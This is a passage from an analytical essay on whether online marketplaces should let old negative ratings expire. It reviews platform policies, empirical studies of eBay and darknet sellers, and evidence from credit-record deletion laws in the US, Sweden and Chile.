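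These protections work best for delivery problems, because a carrier's scan can prove the buyer wrong. They help sellers much less when a buyer misjudges an item's quality, since eBay says it is in no position to contradict buyers' opinions. Airbnb is stricter with hosts, who cannot overturn a removal by arguing that a guest's review was unfair, according to Airbnb's *What happens if a listing or account is suspended, restricted, or removed*. Airbnb deletes a review only if it breaks the site's review policy.

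Airbnb may also withhold Superhost status from hosts with a high rate of removed reviews. This probably discourages hosts from trying to get every bad review taken down, but it could penalise a host who received several fake ones.

Since 2025, eBay has made some bad ratings harder to remove while adding more good ones. At the end of April 2025, UK sellers began receiving automatic positive feedback for tracked orders that arrived on time and drew no complaint or rating from the buyer. Morton (2025, *Other Shoe Drops On eBay Automatic Positive Feedback*) reports that American sellers followed on 3 September 2025. eBay extended the change to Australia in March 2026. If 50 of a seller's 100 buyers leave ratings and one is negative, the seller's percentage is 98%, but it rises to 99% if the 50 silent buyers count as satisfied. Counting missing ratings as good is also the best policy in Dellarocas's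 model. It dilutes a false rating without deleting anything, though it also pushes scores closer to the maximum.

In return, eBay stopped automatically removing negative feedback when a seller had offered free returns and given a refund, or had deducted money for an item that came back damaged. It cited new regulations against suppressing bad reviews. Morton quotes sellers who feared that abusive buyers could now get a refund and still leave a damaging rating.

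On paper, appeals against exclusion are also faster than most windows. In Colorado, drivers have 30 days to appeal, and Uber promises to decide within 14 days unless circumstances outside its control delay it. Some Amazon sellers at risk of losing their offers can keep them by passing a five-question quiz about the defect rate within 72 hours. Those whose offers Amazon has already suspended must submit a plan for doing better, which is awkward for a seller who did nothing wrong. Upwork is slower. An undated copy of its *How we use client feedback to maintain marketplace quality* says that a freelancer blocked from new work after repeated negative feedback can appeal only after six months.

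None of the five platforms' policies includes figures on how often appeals succeed or how many mistaken ratings the platform removes, so we cannot tell how many sellers like Bob still have to wait for a false rating to expire.

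## Who leaves online marketplaces after bad ratings

Sellers with bad ratings leave online marketplaces more often than other sellers do. But forgetting old ratings can keep a reliable seller in the market only if the ratings themselves cause sellers to leave, which is much harder to establish than the correlation.

### After the first negative rating

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed eBay sellers through their feedback histories, using the number of ratings as a stand-in for sales. A seller's sales grew by an average of 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did less damage. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and those who left received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average.

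If sales kept shrinking by 8% a week, they would halve in just over eight weeks. A rule that drops a bad rating after a year would come too late to help many small businesses.

Bad ratings may drive sellers out by putting off buyers, which is the problem forgetting old feedback is supposed to solve. But a failing business also earns bad ratings. A seller who can't pay a supplier ships late, gets complaints and closes, and would have closed even with a spotless record. A seller who has decided to leave also has little reason to serve the last customers well, because a good reputation will soon be worth nothing. The cluster of negative ratings before exit fits this last explanation particularly well, and Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, regard it as consistent with moral hazard.

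The fall in sales growth is also hard to interpret. A negative rating is more likely to arrive in a busy week because more buyers could leave one, and sales might have slowed after a busy week even without the rating.

If the business was already failing or its owner had decided to quit, deleting bad ratings would not keep the seller in the market and might only mislead the last few buyers.

### Exit from a drug market

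Janetos and Tilly (2017), in *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, studied Agora, an online black market. They collected its pages weekly from January 2014 until it closed in August 2015. Their data cover 1,482 sellers of cannabis, MDMA, heroin and cocaine, with 572,266 reviews. Agora's buyers had no money-back guarantee and could not go to court, so they had more reason than eBay's buyers to rely on ratings.

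Reviews ranged from 0 to 5, and the average rating was 4.93. Sellers rated below 4.95 were more likely to leave than those rated above it, both in their first 50 days and later. Sellers lasted 349 days on average, and 38% were still active when the market closed. But a seller counts as having left when their reviews stop, so some of those who left may have opened a new account or moved to a rival market.

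Ratings had little connection with prices for new sellers, probably because buyers learn little from a few reviews. Among cannabis sellers with above-median sales, a rating of 5.00 instead of 4.90 went with prices about 20% higher. But when Janetos and Tilly compared each seller's prices over time, higher ratings went with slightly lower prices. The 20% difference therefore seems to come from comparing different sellers, who may also differ in quality, so it is limited evidence of what a bad rating costs a seller.

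A model fitted to the 824 cannabis sellers estimates the value of a good rating. In the model, a seller's quality is high or low and never changes. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, given the seller's rating and number of sales. Each week, the seller faces a random cost of staying in business and leaves if that cost exceeds the expected profit from staying.

In this model, a drop in rating from 5.00 to 4.99 costs a young high-quality seller about 2% of expected future profit, or $150 for someone who sells 20 grams per order. A young low-quality seller loses about 11%, or $350. The high-quality seller probably loses less because good reviews soon bring the rating back up. The same drop has no effect on a high-quality seller with more than 10,000 sales.

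But a drop of 0.01 is tiny, and a single zero among 500 reviews that are otherwise all fives is enough to cause it. One zero among 50 would lower a newer seller's rating by 0.10, to 4.90, so these percentages do not measure how much one false rating hurts a seller.

### Ratings left by mistake

To measure the effect of an undeserved rating, researchers need ratings they know to be wrong. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, searched eBay's internal records for negative ratings that the buyer agreed to revise after the seller said the buyer had left the wrong feedback by accident.

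They followed all 141,138 US sellers who listed their first item in March 2011 for a year. They compared sellers who received a mistaken negative rating with sellers who never did, before and after the mistake, allowing for the number of sales each had made. These are the estimated changes after a mistaken rating:

| Change per 100 sales | All new sellers | Sellers with at least 86 sales in their first year |
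|---|---|---|
| Ratings of any kind | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Positive ratings | +3.9 | +3.7 |
| Negative ratings | +0.3 | +1.0 |

Most of the extra ratings were positive, but negative ones increased by a larger proportion. For all new sellers, the chance that a sale brought a negative rating rose from about 1.4% to 1.8%. Among the busier sellers, the negative share of ratings rose from about 3.0% to 4.3%. Hui and colleagues describe this as an increase of almost 50%, but they divide the negative ratings from before the mistake by all ratings and those from after it by positive ratings only. Using the same divisor for both periods gives an increase of a little over 40%.

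They attribute the increase to how much buyers learn from a purchase. When a seller has an excellent record, one more purchase hardly changes a buyer's opinion, so the buyer has little reason to report on it. A recent negative rating raises doubts about the seller, so the buyer's own experience becomes more informative. This makes buyers more willing to leave ratings, especially after a bad experience.

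This could also explain why Cabral and Hortaçsu found that later negative ratings arrive faster. Hui, Klein and Stahl point out in *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, that Cabral and Hortaçsu did not separate changes in sellers' behaviour from changes in how buyers rate. For new sellers as a whole, a mistaken rating made negative ratings about 23% more frequent, close to Cabral and Hortaçsu's 25%. Buyers' readiness to complain may therefore explain much of the acceleration, though the comparison is rough, and the margin of error around the 23% runs from about 4% to 43%.

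Sellers could also have responded to the mistaken rating by changing their service. To check this, Hui and colleagues examined purchases made up to 30 days before the mistaken rating but rated after it. These ratings were about one percentage point more likely to be negative than those for purchases both made and rated before the mistake. This is a large difference, since only 2.6% of all new sellers' ratings were neutral or negative. Late deliveries could explain some of the increase, because buyers who are still waiting for a parcel tend to rate late. But the increase was almost the same for purchases made after the mistake, so late deliveries are unlikely to explain all of it.

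After a bad rating, the chance of leaving rose by about four percentage points for sellers with up to 73 positive ratings, but by only about half a point for those with more. This fits the theory and the laboratory results, in which old good ratings also protect sellers.

The study shows that a false negative rating can lead to more negative ratings, but it did not measure sales or exit, so it does not show that false ratings drive reliable sellers out. The effect was also small, at about one extra negative rating per 300 sales for new sellers as a whole.

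Even after the false rating is removed, the later negative ratings it prompted stay on the seller's record, because they describe experiences buyers really had. The mistakes in this study were also discovered fairly quickly, because of eBay's 30-day limit on revision requests. If Alice never discovered her mistake, her rating could influence buyers for much longer.

### How quickly buyers can recognise a good seller

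If a few ratings are enough to identify a good seller, a platform can delete older ones without losing much information. Hui and colleagues estimate that after 25 transactions, a seller's record would correctly identify their type in just over 95% of cases. By then, an average of 17 buyers have left a rating.

This figure comes from a simulation of 10,000 sellers, based partly on a survey of 1,000 online shoppers in the United States. On average, the shoppers put the chance of a good experience at 88% with a high-quality seller and 49% with a low-quality one, and they thought 69% of new sellers were high quality. The simulation also used eBay data on how often buyers leave ratings, which showed that buyers were far more likely to leave one after a good experience.

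Real sellers may be harder to tell apart than the simulated ones. In the arithmetic section, a reliable seller got 2% bad ratings and a poor one 10%. With the same 69% share of good sellers, a complete record of 25 sales would correctly classify only about 86% of sellers. Hui and colleagues' later estimate, from 2022, was much higher, at about 100 transactions, or 65 to 70 ratings, to reveal a seller's type. It also assumes that buyers know the seller's entire history, including which sales received no rating. It therefore provides little support for a window of 25 sales on a real platform.

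Many new sellers would take a long time to build even that short a record. New sellers in the eBay data made an average of 24 sales in their first year, and buyers rated about 62% of all sales, so the average new seller had about 15 ratings after a year. If one of those 15 was an undeserved negative rating, an otherwise perfect record would fall to 93% positive.

### When bad ratings became easier to leave

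In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative feedback. Until then, a buyer who complained risked retaliation. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that when a buyer in the electronics category rated first and left negative or neutral feedback, the seller left negative or neutral feedback in return 37% of the time, compared with 0.04% of the time after positive feedback.

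The change made it safer for buyers to complain about any seller. It is therefore a better test of whether bad ratings cause exit than comparing sellers with good and bad records, who may differ in many other ways. If bad ratings drive sellers out, the change should have caused more low-quality sellers to leave.

The share of negative feedback fell by half even though complaining had become safer. Low scores on eBay's anonymous detailed ratings fell by 19%, and disputes fell by 17%. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement in buyers' experiences to low-quality sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to better service.

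To see how such a division works, suppose two sellers make 100 sales each. The better seller has one bad sale and the worse seller has five, so 3% of all sales are bad. After a reform, the worse seller makes only 50 sales, two of them bad, and the better seller's results stay the same. Now 2% of sales are bad. If the worse seller's sales had fallen but its rate of bad sales had stayed at 5%, 2.33% of all sales would be bad, so the shift in sales accounts for two thirds of the improvement. If we calculate the effect of better service first, the shift accounts for only half.

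The 49% to 77% includes both sellers who left and sellers who stayed but sold less, so it is not an estimate of how many left. Sellers who had retaliated against buyers lost the most business. Before the change, each act of retaliation was associated with 18 fewer sales in the following six months, compared with more than 70 fewer after the change.

The evidence on exit is less clear. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan report that exit rose by 16.5% under one definition and 1.6% under another. The definitions differ only in whether a seller had to be inactive for three months or six. Sellers who left after the change had somewhat better records than those who left before it, which suggests that surviving on eBay now required better service.

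Klein and colleagues studied the same change and found no significant increase in exit. They sampled about 15,000 eBay users who were offering items in five product categories in May 2007 and tracked them until July 2009. Their exit analysis covers those who received enough detailed ratings for eBay to display a score. By May 2009, 33% of sellers with below-median scores had left, compared with 18% of the others, but the exit rate did not change noticeably in May 2008 for either group. Sellers who stayed improved their average score from 4.71 to 4.76, roughly the difference between the 40th and the 60th percentile before the change.

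One reason may be that many complaints were easy to prevent. When Klein and colleagues read 470 negative comments from before the change, 43% mentioned poor communication and 11.5% slow shipping. Sellers who can fix such problems by answering messages and posting parcels sooner will often do that rather than leave. But a reliable seller with an undeserved bad rating has much less to fix.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan object that the sample was largely experienced sellers, who are less likely to leave than newcomers. When they applied their own method to that sample, they still attributed 48% to 58% of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or shrinking. However, Klein and colleagues had also checked whether poorly rated sellers became less active, and found no effect. Klein and colleagues also couldn't rule out a moderate effect on exit, since the margin of error included an increase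 in exits of up to about a third. The 2008 change probably shifted sales away from poor sellers, but it remains uncertain how many of them left because of it.

In 2009, eBay also made its badge for good sellers harder to get. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan mention separate research that found a similar pattern, in which this change affected which sellers made the sales more than how much effort sellers put in.

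### What happens if ratings count for less time

None of these studies varies the decay rule. The 2008 ban on retaliation affected which ratings buyers were willing to leave, not how long ratings counted. eBay also switched to a 12-month feedback percentage that year, and neither study of the ban separates the effects of the two changes.

Janetos and Tilly come closest, because they used their fitted model to simulate different rating systems. They varied how quickly a seller's rating moves towards its long-run level and, separately, how much it fluctuates by chance. When ratings moved faster, the price gap between good and poor sellers widened. Adding some noise to the ratings kept poor sellers in the market longer because buyers had more trouble recognising them. With still more noise, good sellers began to leave because they could no longer show that they were better.

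In these simulations, too much noise in ratings can drive good sellers out of the market, even when buyers interpret the ratings correctly. If ratings carry no information, all sellers leave as soon as they can. A lower forgetting factor would make ratings respond faster but also make them noisier, so the simulations do not show whether it would keep more good sellers in the market. They also leave out one of the main benefits of forgetting, because sellers in the model never improve.

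A direct test would compare similar sellers whose records last for different lengths of time. eBay's UK rules might make this possible, because the period over which defects count shortens once a seller passes 400 recent sales. If the shorter period keeps sellers in business, those just above 400 sales should leave less often than those just below. A researcher would have to check that sellers do not push their sales past 400 to get the shorter period, and could learn little about newcomers from this comparison because they rarely sell that much. Lending provides more direct evidence on deletion, because credit bureaus have erased borrowers' bad records.

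## What happened when bad credit records were erased

Credit bureaus collect records of loans and missed payments and show them to lenders. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019) note in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* that in 2007, more than 90% of countries with credit bureaus also had rules that erased defaults after a set time. The law sets this deadline, so it doesn't depend on how a borrower is doing that month. If a borrower gets more credit just after a bad record disappears, and similar borrowers whose records remain do not, deletion is probably the reason. Marketplace data have seldom allowed this kind of comparison, because a seller's bad ratings and falling sales may have a common cause.

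### More credit and sometimes more work

US credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy from a person's file after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed 44,353 people who had gone bankrupt and compared how their credit changed in the year the bankruptcy disappeared with how it changed in other years.

Deletion helped people whose files were otherwise good. Past bankrupts with the best credit scores moved ahead of another 19% of the general population. In a slightly wider group with good scores, credit card limits rose by about $1,800 more than expected. People with very low scores gained almost nothing, probably because their files still contained many other bad records.

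In Sweden, the records show late payments, called arrears, which are often much less serious. An arrear can be for as little as 100 kronor, about $13. In *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, Bos and Nakamura (2014) point out that some arrears come from forgetfulness, accidents or legal disputes. Such arrears are the closest thing in the credit studies to Alice's mistaken rating, although the payments really were late.

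Until October 2003, the leading Swedish credit bureau deleted arrears only at the end of the calendar year, so an arrear from January could stay on file for almost four years. The bureau then began deleting each arrear exactly three years after it arose, which cut the average retention period from three and a half years to three. When a person's last arrear was deleted, the bureau's estimate of their risk of default fell by an average of 14 percentage points. Their number of loans and total credit limit, which had been flat or falling, then grew by more than half.

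In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) used the same change to study employment, since many Swedish employers check applicants' credit records. Their sample was 15,232 pawnshop customers who fell into arrears in 2000 or 2001 and then had no new arrears for 20 months. Those who fell into arrears early in 2000 waited about six months longer for a clean record than those who did so early in 2001. The researchers compared these two groups. They used people who fell into arrears late in each year to adjust for other differences between the years.

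Deleting arrears from credit files earlier raised the share of people employed for the whole year by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 43%. Each extra year that an arrear stayed on file cost the borrower about $1,000 in wages, four times the loss in credit.

Deleting bad credit records does not always help people find work. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) found that removing US bankruptcy records greatly raised credit limits but had no effect on employment or earnings. They explain that a hidden bankruptcy predicts credit trouble but not success in the labour market. The Swedish sample was also unusually poor, and the benefit there came almost entirely from people with little schooling, who had fewer other ways to impress an employer.

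### Whether people used the second chance well

Musto found that past bankrupts in the United States had higher credit scores after their bankruptcy records were deleted, but the gain disappeared within a year. Eighteen months after deletion, their scores were about ten points lower than their earlier scores predicted. This estimate comes from only 96 people, but a larger sample showed a similar reversal. People in that sample also owed about $8,200 more than expected and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concludes that deletion led lenders to give them too much credit.

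The result suggests that a record can remain informative for ten years. But the evidence that deletion increased credit is stronger than the evidence that it caused the later trouble. To study the later trouble, Musto compared past bankrupts with people who had no bankruptcy on file, not with bankrupts whose records remained. If past bankrupts tend to get into trouble again anyway, some of the decline would have happened without deletion.

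The Swedish borrowers did better. Their estimated default risk rose slightly after the initial fall but stayed well below its old level for more than two years. According to a summary of another version of the study, also called *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, fewer than 27% defaulted again within two years of deletion.

Bos and Nakamura suggest two explanations. Some arrears may have been slips that revealed little about the borrower, or borrowers may have become more careful because they again had a good record to lose. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If slips were the main reason, the result would support the idea that deletion helps people with undeserved bad records. The contrast with American bankrupts fits the first explanation, but the two countries also differ in their retention periods and lending practices.

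Among about 4,600 pawnshop customers, however, those who waited exactly three years for an old arrear to be erased went on to acquire new arrears at a rate about 15% higher than those who had waited several months longer. The shorter penalty may have made them less afraid of another. A longer wait may also screen people better, because those who are likely to default again may do so while the old arrear is still on file, which keeps them excluded.

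That screening works only if people have bills to pay while they wait. A seller completely locked out of a marketplace makes no sales, so a longer wait gives no evidence of whether they have improved.

Bos and colleagues showed that employers gave more people a chance. They did not measure how well those people performed in the jobs they got, so their study doesn't show whether the employers were satisfied.

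### What people with clean records paid

The studies described so far mainly followed people whose bad records disappeared, but in Chile, Liberman and colleagues could also measure what happened to everyone else. In February 2012, a new law forced credit bureaus to stop reporting existing defaults for anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, about $5,000. This gave a clean record to 21% of Chilean adults. According to press reports, the law was meant to help people who had fallen into financial trouble because of the 2010 earthquake. Banks could still see missed payments to other banks, but no longer those to department stores or utilities.

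Liberman and colleagues trained a computer model to predict who would default, once with the deleted records and once without them. They sorted borrowers by how much the prediction changed, to approximate what banks could still work out. Without the deleted records, most people with defaults looked safer and most others looked riskier. The researchers compared each group's new borrowing over six months with that of people whose predicted risk had hardly changed.

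| | Borrowers who looked safer after deletion | Borrowers who looked riskier after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 608,000 | 2.1 million |
| Change in predicted risk of default | −29% | +22% |
| Change in new borrowing | +11.8% | −6.4% |
| Average change per person | +$34 | −$28 |
| Total change | +$20 million | −$60 million |

Nearly everyone in the group that lost credit had a clean record before the law. Each person in this group lost a little less than each person in the other group gained, but this group was more than three times as large. Total borrowing by the two groups fell by 3.5%, although the law was meant to give people more access to credit.

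Poorer borrowers lost the most relative to what they borrowed. Apart from having no defaults, the people who lost most were much like those the law was meant to help. The typical interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to about 31% immediately after deletion and to almost 35% within a year. Rates on large loans did not change, so a general rise in interest rates is an unlikely explanation.

These estimates assume that deletion did not affect borrowers whose predicted risk stayed about the same. Liberman and colleagues tested this by comparing people in that group whose defaults were just below the 2.5 million peso limit with people just above it, whose records remained. Borrowing changed by about the same amount on both sides of the limit, so the assumption seems reasonable.

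The evidence on later defaults in Chile is less clear. Three years after the deletion, almost as many people had a default on file as before it. Some of them had defaulted before the deletion and others had not, so the total does not show how many people defaulted again after their records were erased. Among people who took out new loans, the default rate did not change statistically significantly in either group.

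In Liberman and colleagues' main welfare calculation, deletion increased the losses from adverse selection by 66%. Deletion avoided a net welfare loss only if lenders charged far more than their costs, especially to risky borrowers. The calculation leaves out benefits outside the credit market, such as easier access to jobs. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022), in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, find that deleting US bankruptcy records helps people with past bankruptcies substantially and reduces total welfare only modestly.

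When bad credit records were erased, people with clean records lost more if they resembled the people whose records were erased. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* examines a 2017 purge that removed public records other than bankruptcies from US credit files. People whose records were removed got credit card limits 6% higher. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from those in parts of the market where these records had been common to those in parts where they had been rare.

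In Sweden, lenders began to require slightly better credit scores after the government announced that bad records would be kept for less time, but Bos and Nakamura found that total unsecured lending continued to grow. This is weak evidence that the change increased lending, because the growth had begun earlier. Still, keeping records for half a year less probably harms people with clean records much less than erasing the defaults of a fifth of all adults at once.

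### From loans to ratings

In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo use the same model for credit records and online feedback, so the harm to people with clean records should also arise on marketplaces. Suppose, as in the arithmetic section, that reliable sellers get 2% bad ratings and poor ones get 10%. If 5% of the sellers with clean records are poor ones whose bad ratings have expired, a buyer who picks a seller with a clean record at random has a 2.4% chance of a bad purchase. If the share is 20%, the chance is 3.6%, almost twice the 2% chance with a reliable seller.

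How much reliable sellers lose when old ratings disappear depends on what else buyers can see. A lender who can no longer see a past default can still check a borrower's current debts, and can charge a higher interest rate instead of refusing the loan. Someone buying a phone case from a stranger has little information except the rating, and may choose another seller. But a bad purchase usually costs a buyer much less than a default costs a lender, so buyers may be more willing to take the risk.

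Deletion may also help a locked-out seller less than it helped borrowers. The bankrupts who benefited most in Musto's study had built up good records since their bankruptcy, and credit bureaus kept those records when they deleted the bankruptcy. These borrowers could build good records because bankruptcy had not shut them out of credit completely. Musto cites an earlier study in which 53% of people had at least one new source of credit within five years of filing. A locked-out seller has no recent sales from which to build a good record, and a rolling window removes the old good ratings along with the bad ones.

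American lenders also sought out people with newly clean files. Card companies sent about three billion pre-approved offers a year, and people began to get new cards about six months after their bad records were deleted. Buyers do not search for sellers whose bad ratings have just expired, so deleting the ratings may not be enough to bring customers back.

In the Swedish job study, lenders could see how many arrears a person had, but employers could see only whether there were any. Bos and colleagues found that deleting the records increased employment about equally for people with few arrears and people with many, but increased credit only for those with many. One explanation is that lenders already treated a few arrears as a minor problem, while employers could not tell whether a person had few or many. If so, a platform could help a seller like Bob by showing buyers that he has one bad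 rating among many good ones, instead of just taking away a badge. However, the number of arrears was not random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Most of these studies also provide little evidence on whether people behave worse when they expect deletion. The Chilean law applied only to defaults that had already happened, so people could not default in order to benefit from it. A marketplace seller usually knows the retention period and can take it into account before cheating. Musto points out that knowing when the record will disappear could make bankruptcy more attractive, but could also give people who have gone bankrupt a reason to manage their credit well until then.

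Borrowers also cannot easily change their identity, whereas a seller with a bad record may be able to open a new account. Sellers who wait for a bad rating to expire are likely to be those with the most to lose by starting again, such as those with many good ratings. They may well be more reliable than the average borrower whose default is erased. If so, deleting their bad ratings would harm other sellers less than one would expect from the Chilean figures.

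None of the credit studies measures whether deleting bad records keeps a business open. A borrower can go without new credit for three years and apply again when the record is clean. But the eBay data suggest that a seller whose sales fall after a bad rating may leave the market long before three years have passed.
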